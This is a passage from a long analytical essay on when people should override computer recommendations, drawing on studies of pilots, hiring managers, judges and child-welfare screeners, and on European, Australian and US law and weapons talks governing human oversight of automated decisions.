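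Pilots still often fail to follow the orders. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 orders that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. The results in the table come from a summary of that work, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*.

| Pilots' response | Strict method, after 8 seconds | Lenient method, after 8 seconds | Strict method, after 12 seconds | Lenient method, after 12 seconds |
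|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the order | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Went the opposite way | 34% | 1% | 17% | 1% |

The methods give such different results because the strict one measures only vertical speed. Under the ICAO standard, a pilot in level flight has five seconds to react to an order to descend, and the aircraft then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required speed. Even a pilot who followed the standard exactly would fail the strict test at eight seconds. An aircraft that had been climbing could still be climbing when the researchers measured it. The lenient method allows for this, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends it for airlines' own monitoring.

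So the claim that a third of pilots flew the wrong way is probably an artefact of the method. But even on the lenient measure, pilots responded properly to only a little over half of the orders, although the rule against overriding them was by then well over a decade old. Airline pilots did better than cargo, military and business pilots. Correct responses increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, which is good evidence that compliance helps.

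The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Slow reactions may account for much of it, in which case many of these failures were not overrides. Mistrust could also play a part. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reported that two-thirds of orders told pilots to level off. TCAS often issues these when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly towards altitudes that a controller has correctly set 1,000 feet apart. A pilot who knows this may suspect that the order is unnecessary, and will often be right. Orders are also rare, so pilots get little practice in following them. The first edition of the study found one for roughly every 6,600 flight hours.

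Some crews avoid the orders altogether. On an average day, about 50 aircraft flew with TCAS set to warn of traffic but not to give orders.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

In most jobs, researchers can't replay an override second by second, as investigators can replay a flight, so they have to compare groups of decisions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a computerised test for low-skilled service jobs, such as call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, from most to least promising, but managers could still hire whomever they liked.

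The firms introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 15% longer, which mattered to firms that kept losing people soon after training them. The researchers then counted exceptions, in which a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. When managers had similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed, they should have hired better workers.

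Managers may have had good reasons to hire yellow applicants over green ones. A green applicant might have taken another job or been unable to start on Monday. But some green applicants whom managers had passed over got jobs at the same firms later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them. Managers might also have been choosing people who worked faster, even if they left sooner, but the researchers found no sign of that in the output figures they had for some of the workers.

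The study is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often, but much weaker evidence that they should never have overruled it, because some of their overrides could have been excellent even if a larger number were poor.

### Judges who depart from a bail algorithm

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges individually. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial and could override it.

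Such decisions are hard to score because the court learns whether a defendant would commit an offence or fail to return for trial only if the judge releases him. The researchers got round this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Different judges saw similar defendants but released different proportions of them, so the researchers could estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved, and then compare each judge's overrides with the algorithm's choices.

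In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking events, but the evidence for this explanation is only suggestive.

A judge whose overrides are no better than random has a *d′* of zero. Even if she has the confidence, time and freedom to override the computer, defendants would be better off if she never did. But a court that banned overrides based on average results would lose the corrections made by the best tenth of its judges.

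### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Call screeners at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. They decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation, using a program that scores the risk from 1 to 20. The county expected them to investigate the highest-scoring cases unless a supervisor agreed to an exception.

For a while, a technical fault gave the program incorrect data about some families, so it displayed the wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores it should have shown and compared both sets with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

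The screeners could do this because they had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. The fault resembles the nurse's mistyped blood result, except that the screeners had other information to compare it with. But the study only measures how well they coped with miscalculated scores. A score calculated correctly from accurate data can also be a bad guide to what is happening in a child's home, and the study doesn't measure how well the screeners would have spotted such a case.

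Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, found another benefit in the same county. The gap between the proportions of Black and white children referred for investigation was 9 percentage points with the screeners' decisions, and would have been 20 if the program alone had decided. The smaller gap doesn't by itself prove that each changed decision was better for the child.

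The screeners probably did better than the hiring managers partly because their extra information was better. A caller's account of last night bears directly on whether a child is in danger. A manager's impression from an interview may feel just as informative but be little help in predicting whether someone will still be in a telephone job in six months.

### People and AI together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

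Whether the person or the AI was better at the task matters more than the average result. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. This fits the difference between the best and worst judges, and suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust a computer. Combining people and AI hurt performance most in tasks that involved making decisions, and worked better in tasks that involved creating something.

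Nearly all the experiments measured average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters. A person whose overrides got ten easy cases wrong and prevented one death would lower average accuracy but could still be well worth having.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with a newer model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases and gave half of the physicians access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access was evidently not enough to get physicians to use its better answers. But the test left out what a physician at the bedside does best, because other doctors had already examined the patients and written up the relevant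 facts.

In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human-AI synergy* (2025), Berger and colleagues reanalyzed the experiments that Vaccaro and her co-authors collected and interpreted them more hopefully. Most of the experiments gave participants no feedback on whether their answers were right, and combinations of people and AI did relatively better in those that did. Other differences between the experiments might explain this result, but it is very plausible that feedback helps. A judge who never finds out how the people she detained would have behaved has little chance to learn which of her overrides were mistakes.

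### Four to one

Whether overriding the computer helps depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, as well as how many there are. The careful nurse described earlier refuses 12 wrong orders and 49 right ones in every 1,000. Her refusals do more good than harm only if preventing an error matters more than 49/12, or about 4.1, times as much as avoiding a false refusal. With the weights used earlier, 100 for preventing harm and 20 for a false refusal, the ratio is 5, so her refusals do more good (1,200) than harm (980).

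The next table shows how the break-even point changes with the quality of the program if she still catches 60% of the wrong orders and refuses 5% of the right ones.

| Wrong orders per 1,000 | Justified refusals | False refusals | How many times worse an error must be than a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 40 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 12 | 49 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 50 | 42 |

With the worst program, a nurse should refuse even if refusing a correct order does more harm than carrying out a wrong one. With the best program, her refusals do more harm than good unless carrying out a wrong order is about 42 times as harmful as refusing a correct one. A hospital that installed a better program could therefore make its nurses' refusals harmful overall if they kept refusing as readily as before.

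She passes the test, so she should keep the power to refuse, but she should use it less. If she refused only when nearly certain, she would stop 7 wrong orders and refuse 10 right ones, preventing 700 in harm and causing 200. Her net benefit would be 500 instead of 220. Her current approach catches five more errors but adds 39 false refusals, which is worthwhile only if carrying out a wrong order is at least about eight times as bad as refusing a right one.

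A fourfold overdose of a blood thinner probably meets the four-to-one test, because it might kill the patient, whereas withholding a correct dose for twenty minutes while somebody calls the laboratory usually does little harm. It might fail the test if refusing meant that the patient went without the drug all night. Bombing a house because a name is on Lavender's list should meet the test easily in most cases, since a mistake kills people and a commander can often wait for another check. It would be a closer call if waiting allowed an attack that killed others.

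Overriding TCAS is very hard to justify, because the error a pilot could prevent by refusing is usually an unnecessary change of altitude, while a mistaken refusal could kill hundreds of people. Overriding the computer's choice of box is also hard to justify unless the packer can see that the last item won't fit, because a wrong box and a needless change of box both waste a little cardboard or time. Managers who overrule a hiring test replace one recruit with another, so wrongly overruling the test does about as much harm as wrongly following it. Overruling it would therefore help only if managers were right more than half the time, and the study of the 15 firms suggests that they were not.

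Bail is harder to classify because mistakes harm different people. A defendant wrongly held in jail may lose his job or his home, and a stranger may be hurt if the court releases a dangerous man. Judges also face unequal blame. A newspaper may report the crime of someone a judge released against the algorithm's advice, but there is no crime to report when a judge detains a man who would never have committed one. A judge who weighs the consequences for herself could therefore benefit from overriding the algorithm to detain someone, even when it does the public more harm than good.

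## How law separates a decision from a recommendation

Many laws give people rights against decisions that a computer makes alone, such as the right to have a person review the case. People can lose those rights if somebody signs the decision, even if that person looked only at the computer's answer. For example, a defendant whom a judge jails after reading an algorithm's score cannot easily complain that a computer jailed him, because the judge signed the order. An organisation that wants to avoid the duties attached to automated decisions therefore has a reason to call its computer's output a recommendation.

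The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

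Requiring a signature on every decision can take staff time away from proper checks. If the five staff at the benefits office that decides 3,000 claims a day glance at every file for 36 seconds, the office can argue that none of its decisions is solely automated. If it admitted that the computer decides, staff could use their time to help claimants who asked for a review. If 5% asked, the share of patients Cigna expected to appeal, staff would have 150 files a day and 12 minutes for each, which is ample time for a proper check.

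That wouldn't necessarily catch more errors. If claimants with a wrong decision were no more likely than anyone else to ask for a review, only 3 of the day's 60 errors would be reviewed, about as many as staff would have stopped by glancing at everything. The claimants who lose most are those who know their decision is wrong and would have asked for a review.

### SCHUFA's score

Courts can refuse to accept a person's signature as proof that the person made the decision. In a German case, a bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. It described its method in general terms but would not reveal how it weighted the information. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

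The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2023 (case C-634/21), holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The EU judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman would have to ask the bank about a score it couldn't explain, while SCHUFA, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

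This test is close to asking whether a patient would have received a different dose if the computer had displayed a different number. It depends on what people do with the output, not what the organisation calls it. But the court did not say what counts as "strongly". A bank that refuses 99 of every 100 people with low scores almost certainly meets the test. A bank that refuses 70 is harder to judge, because some of those people have debts or unstable incomes that would have led a careful banker to refuse them without seeing the score. The ruling also makes SCHUFA's duties depend on how its customers use its scores, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and a recommendation at another.

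Courts have applied similar reasoning to computers that manage workers. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the company had not shown this review was much more than symbolic, and it treated the closures as automated decisions.

### Red, amber and green

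UK legislation takes a similar approach. Article 22A of the UK GDPR, which Parliament added in 2025, treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The regulator, the ICO, applies this to recruitment in *Meaningful human involvement*. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Simply applying the computer's result does not count as meaningful involvement.

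Most of the employers the ICO dealt with thought they were using recruitment software as decision support. They had told managers to look at each candidate's score and choose manually who went through to the next stage. The ICO concluded from the evidence it saw that, in practice, employers were using these tools to make solely automated decisions. Managers were often unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

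In the ICO's example, software rates each job applicant red, amber or green. The hiring manager has been trained to review everybody, but she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red candidates' rejections solely automated, even though she clicked the button for each one. A green candidate in the same round may get a properly human decision. The ICO also rejects the argument that people were involved because recruiters chose the weights behind the scores. They chose the weights before anybody applied, so that choice could not change the outcome for a particular person.

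Employers can lawfully either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate, or admit that the software decides and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. These include telling candidates about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. Having a person spend four minutes on each of 1,000 applicants takes about 67 hours, and many employers bought the software to avoid that work.

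The second choice isn't always worse for applicants. In the study of 15 firms, when managers overruled a hiring test more often, the people they hired left sooner, so adding a manager's judgement does not guarantee better decisions. The bad outcome is the one the ICO kept finding, where candidates get neither a real review nor the rights that should replace it. Candidates can't easily detect this, because a rejection email doesn't show how long the manager looked at their answers. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on the regulator's willingness to inspect records.

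### A tax letter and a prison sentence

European law gives people more protection when nobody has thought about their case. An Australian court reached almost the opposite result in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich owed tax and interest. The tax office sent him a letter indicating he could settle the debt by paying about A$839,000 by a certain date, and he paid. The office then told him he still owed interest. A computer had produced the letter from a template after an officer entered some information, and the officer had never decided to waive the interest.

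Two of the three judges on the Federal Court's appeal bench held that the letter was not a decision, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it outwardly. Nobody had gone through that process, so the tax office was not bound by the letter. Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with governments' growing use of automation, and that Pintarich was entitled to treat an official letter as what it appeared to be.

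Australian courts can usually review an official's decision, but if a fully automated refusal isn't a decision under the majority's rule, they may have nothing to review when someone challenges it. Some Australian statutes avoid this by treating a computer's output as the decision of a named official. The official is then legally responsible, even if she never looked at the case.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide how much a judge could rely on a computer's risk scores. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges after police linked him to a car used in a shooting. A report prepared for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimated his risk of reoffending and rated it high. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis argued that using them was unfair, partly because the company kept secret how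 it weighted the factors, so he could not challenge the scores' accuracy.

The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give reasons that support the sentence without them. Reports containing the scores must carry warnings, such as that the program's method is secret and that it predicts the behaviour of groups, not of a particular person.

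Much depended on the sentencing judge's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. If that was true, the score did not determine the sentence. But a judge who has seen a high score may find it hard to know what he would have done without it, just as the mammography readers who followed a wrong suggestion may have believed they had decided for themselves. The warnings seem unlikely to help much, because a judge can't tell from them which scores are wrong.

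### Duties under the AI Act

Another approach is to regulate systems that support decisions as well as those that make them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to assess applicants or workers and that lenders use to assess borrowers. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not if they profile people.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) points out that this organisation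 controls much of what makes an override possible, such as how much time reviewers have and how their productivity is measured.

None of these duties was in force for high-risk systems in December 2026. Most were due to apply from August that year, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

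Schwemer and Koivisto complain in *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that Article 14 presumes overseers with "almost superhuman capacities". The criticism is fair if one person must monitor, detect, interpret and intervene all day. But Article 14 mostly sets out what developers' products must allow people to do. A hospital could buy a dosing program with a good override button and then give the nurse sixty orders an hour. Whether that breached Article 26 would depend on how strictly regulators read the word "support", since the Act sets no minimum time for a review.

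The table compares the Act with the Platform Work Directive, an EU law on people who find work through apps, using the conditions an override needs.

| What an override needs | AI Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A position where refusal matters | Overseers can disregard or reverse an output and stop the system | Overseers can override decisions, and only a person may close a worker's account |
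| Knowledge | Competence, training and an understanding of the system's limits | Competence and training |
| Time | "Necessary support", with no minimum | "Sufficient human resources", with no minimum |
| Freedom to refuse | Authority, but no specific protection for overriding | Authority, and protection from dismissal and other punishment |
| Nobody who can easily do it instead | Two people must usually confirm a remote biometric identification | No rule |

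### Apps that direct workers

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) comes closest to a law on computer systems that give people orders. A delivery app tells a rider where to go and what to carry, and the rider makes the delivery. The directive's rules cover decisions that an automated system makes or supports, so a platform can't avoid them by having a person approve the decisions.

Platforms must have enough people to oversee these systems and must evaluate their effects on workers at least every two years. Overseers need the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing it. This protection lowers *K*, the penalty for refusing. An overseer who reversed 50 decisions and got 20 wrong would still have some protection if she was doing her job. Disciplining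 overseers for missing a target like the one STAT alleged at naviHealth would be hard to reconcile with this protection.

A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can also ask for an explanation of an automated decision and, if the decision is more serious, request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. The weakness is again that the human may do very little. Someone at the platform could close 50 accounts in ten seconds, the way Cigna's doctors denied claims, and the company would say that a person had decided. The rules on competence and authority give a court grounds to disagree, but the court would need to know what the person did in that time.

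The rider gets less help, because the protection from dismissal covers the overseers whom the platform appoints, not their subordinates. If the app sends her out on an icy night, she can refuse and later contest any punishment, but two weeks is a long time to wait if she needs Friday's wages. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that some workers in the United States and other countries said bonuses, ratings and other algorithmic pressures had pushed them into accepting unsafe orders. The directive forbids platforms to use their systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. That rule could matter more to her than all the provisions on overseers, but only if it is enforced.

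A rider may also gain protection by being classified as an employee. The EU's platform work directive presumes that she is one if the facts show that a platform directs and controls her work, and the company must then prove otherwise. According to The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), those facts include the use of automated monitoring and decision-making, and a carefully drafted self-employment contract counts for little if the app is effectively managing the person. Orders from an app are therefore evidence that the rider is an employee. Platforms might respond by replacing orders with suggestions backed by bonuses, which could leave riders no freer than before.

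Many people who take orders from computers fall outside the directive. Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive* explains that the directive covers services that customers request and that a company provides at least partly remotely, through a website or app. An ordinary hospital ward does not fit this description, and the Stockholm café that Mona runs probably doesn't either, as long as it serves customers at the counter.

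### After 2 December 2026

The directive mostly takes effect through national laws, which EU members had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which cites a survey by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive, and around ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Spain and Belgium had introduced presumptions of employment in 2021 and 2023.

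Human Rights Watch reports that Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft by late November. Poland had published one in August, and The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) describes it as going well beyond the minimum. Under it, Polish labour inspectors could start reclassifying a worker without waiting for her to complain.

On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. It can take governments to court if they don't. In 2025 the EU's court fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a separate directive on whistleblowers. Such fines go to the EU and don't directly help a rider in Berlin. She generally can't rely on a directive against a private company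 until Germany has passed a law to implement it. Employers' groups have also asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the gig-work directive, which gives governments that dislike it a reason to wait.

### Weapons and nuclear launch

Governments have argued for more than a decade about where to draw a similar line for weapons. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting in Geneva agreed on a description of a lethal autonomous weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes the description, which says the system must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

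The phrase works much like "solely" in Article 22. Lavender appears to fall outside it, because an officer authorised each bombing, however briefly he looked at the name. A treaty limited to weapons that need no human intervention would not cover that practice, although the ordinary laws of war still apply to it.

The description may also be broader than it looks. Aurel Sari notes in EJIL: Talk! that it depends on what a system is capable of and no longer requires the parts to be functionally integrated. In a network of sensors, analytical software and weapons, different parts may identify or attack a target on different days. Equipment that isn't itself a weapon could then count as part of a weapon because it might supply the targeting data. On that reading, Lavender might count if an army connected it to drones that could attack by themselves. The chair of the talks said the change of wording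 made no real difference, but Sari doubts this.

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to a binding treaty. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington sought flexibility on how the text dealt with human judgement. This fits the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who decides to switch on a missile defence system for an hour may have exercised appropriate judgement, even if nobody can veto individual shots.

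The campaign group Stop Killer Robots said governments had diluted the text in the final hours. Human Rights Watch also said in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text fell short of the progress made in the talks, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

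The decisive meeting was the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts had been working. It ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that states instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. About 100 countries had supported regulating weapons with little or no human oversight, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

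Nuclear powers have more readily promised human control, at least in general terms. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither statement is a treaty or includes a way to check compliance.

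The 2022 wording also covers the information that reaches the decision maker. If a computer wrongly reports an attack and a president has six minutes to respond, he could make the decision himself and still have little idea whether the report was true. On Thompson's account, a person in Perimeter's bunker decides whether to press the button, so the system would arguably satisfy the 2024 wording. It would be less likely to satisfy the 2022 wording, because instruments supply most of what that person knows.

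### Who takes the blame

All these rules assume that a person can do something useful when the computer is wrong. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted solely automated decisions, some stressed that officials kept their discretion, and others required meaningful human input. Green argued from experimental evidence that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by saying that a person always makes the final decision.

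Cigna's denials support the second argument. State rules required a doctor's review, so each denial carried a doctor's signature, which made the process look more careful than it was. Without those rules, Cigna would have had to defend its list of accepted tests as the basis for its decisions.

Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that any human oversight they proposed would work, and to submit both to public review before adopting the system. The burden of proof would fall on the agency instead of the people its decisions affect. He did not want to remove people from decisions. His standard is demanding, and a fair comparison would apply it to the existing process too, because officials who work without a computer also make mistakes, and few agencies have measured how many.

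The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish identified another harm in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over it, and so protect the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems they had to work with.

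In a later example, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the woman employed to watch the road, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators. Uber had chosen to rely on a person watching the car, although people tend to stop watching a car that nearly always drives correctly.

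Blaming operators unfairly might be justified if it made them more careful, but fear of punishment would make the nurse more willing to refuse without making her better at spotting errors. If she cannot detect a mistyped blood result, punishing her does not prevent the harm and only changes who suffers for it afterwards.

Defenders of oversight rules can point out, as Crootof, Kaminski and Price do in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. The person may also slow a process down, give someone who has lost a benefit a human to talk to, or answer for the result. This is a good reason not to judge every oversight rule by its error rate. The defense is weaker when the person has no real control, since making her answer for the result is then what Elish warned about. It is also weaker when the review is empty, because a claimant gains little dignity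 from a doctor who never opens the file.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or biased and proposes rules to guard against this. His safeguards include collective decisions, limited terms for overseers and further scrutiny of their work. These would address some of Green's objections, but each requires more staff and time, and the benefits office bought its computer to save both.

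The most persuasive reply to Green's criticism is how courts and regulators have applied the rules. In the SCHUFA and Uber rulings and the ICO's findings, a rule about human involvement helped to expose a computer's decision instead of excusing it. The criticism is much stronger against laws that count any signature as human involvement. But the rulings and findings required a complaint or an investigation, and most people who receive an automated refusal never start one.

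Putting the legal duty on the organisation would also reduce the crumple-zone effect. Under the AI Act, a company that fails to give its overseers the necessary authority or support could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This gives the company a reason to fix the problem before an accident. However, it could still blame the overseer afterwards, and she is less likely than the company to have a good lawyer.

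## Making override work and testing whether it does

A company that wants to avoid such a fine needs to know whether its overseers can stop a bad decision. It can check that they have training and written permission to refuse, but a nurse may have both and still give every dose on the screen. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. Causal power is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk and how to avert it. An overseer has self-control if she can choose any course open to her and follow it through, which somebody too tired or bored to concentrate can't do. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. By the paper's definition, the first three conditions are enough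 to make her morally responsible for what happens, much as in Cass's account.

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, looks instead for signs that a person's involvement is only nominal. He calls a process quasi-automated if it is essentially automatic but includes a person as a rubber stamp. One of his cases, border searches, works much like a commanding system. Police software uses airline booking records and social media data to estimate how likely each passenger is to belong to a particular group of criminals. An officer has to carry out the search and could in theory ignore the software, but Wagner thinks officers hardly ever do. One reason is that the police also use the searches to check their software, so even a search that finds nothing is useful to them.

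His evidence for how rarely officers refuse is thin because it comes largely from conversations with people who know the field. The table applies his seven criteria on the assumption that he is right.

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Border searches |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for each case | A border guard has about 12 seconds to assess an ordinary traveller |
| Qualification | The person is poorly qualified for the task | Officers know how to search people, but may not know how to judge a statistical prediction |
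| Liability | The person would take much of the legal blame | Officers are personally liable for mistakes, and the software's developers are not |
| Support | The person gets little help with demanding work | Unclear |
| Adaptation | The person has to fit in with the system | Officers search whomever the software picks, though some can help adjust it later |
| Information | The person lacks relevant facts | Officers may not know why the software picked this passenger |
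| Agency | The person very rarely disagrees | Officers apparently almost never disagree |

The four conditions give a similar result. The officer has causal power as long as no colleague searches the passenger instead. His epistemic access is poor if he has only seconds and doesn't know the software's reasons. Even if he is alert and sober, he can't choose to let somebody through if he has to search everyone on the list. He may also want to spare innocent people, while his superiors want results they can use to adjust the software.

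Wagner's criteria would miss some bad overseers. An officer who overrode the software whenever the passenger was white would disagree with it regularly, so he would seem to have plenty of agency. Sterz and colleagues would call him ineffective because of his intentions. Liability alone is weak evidence that a person lacks control, because a surgeon may be liable for an operation she fully controls. It is stronger evidence when the person also lacks time or information.

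### Answering before the computer does

One way to keep the computer's answer from influencing a nurse is to ask for hers first. She would enter the dose she thinks is right before the screen showed the computer's. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they make people think before they can accept a suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment with 199 Americans, who looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. For others, the researchers initially withheld the suggestion, for example by asking them to answer first or making them wait.

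| | No computer | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Making people wait for the AI's suggestion more than tripled the share who found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but those who waited still did much worse than people who had no computer. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both groups that saw suggestions. This implies that when the AI was right, people who had to wait chose correctly slightly less often (about 67% of the time, compared with 72%). On a ward where only 2% of orders are wrong, even a small loss on the right orders could outweigh a large gain on the wrong ones, unless mistakes on the wrong orders are much more serious.

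The experiment pooled three ways of holding the suggestion back and found no significant difference between them, so it doesn't show that asking for an answer first works better than a simple delay. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tests this more directly. In its first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three criminal cases with witness statements and judged whether each defendant was guilty. Half saw an AI's assessment before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards. In the third case, the AI contradicted the witnesses. Across this and a second experiment, the AI's mistakes reduced accuracy most when people saw its assessment first.

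Agudo and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Participants did best when they made a prediction, saw the algorithm's, and then made another. They did worse when they saw the algorithm's prediction first or never saw it.

The method doesn't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. They had especially little effect for people who don't enjoy thinking hard. In the meal experiment, people who enjoy hard thinking got the complete replacement right more often when the researchers held back a wrong suggestion, while the improvement for others was too small to rule out chance. But both groups got much better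 at finding the ingredient to replace.

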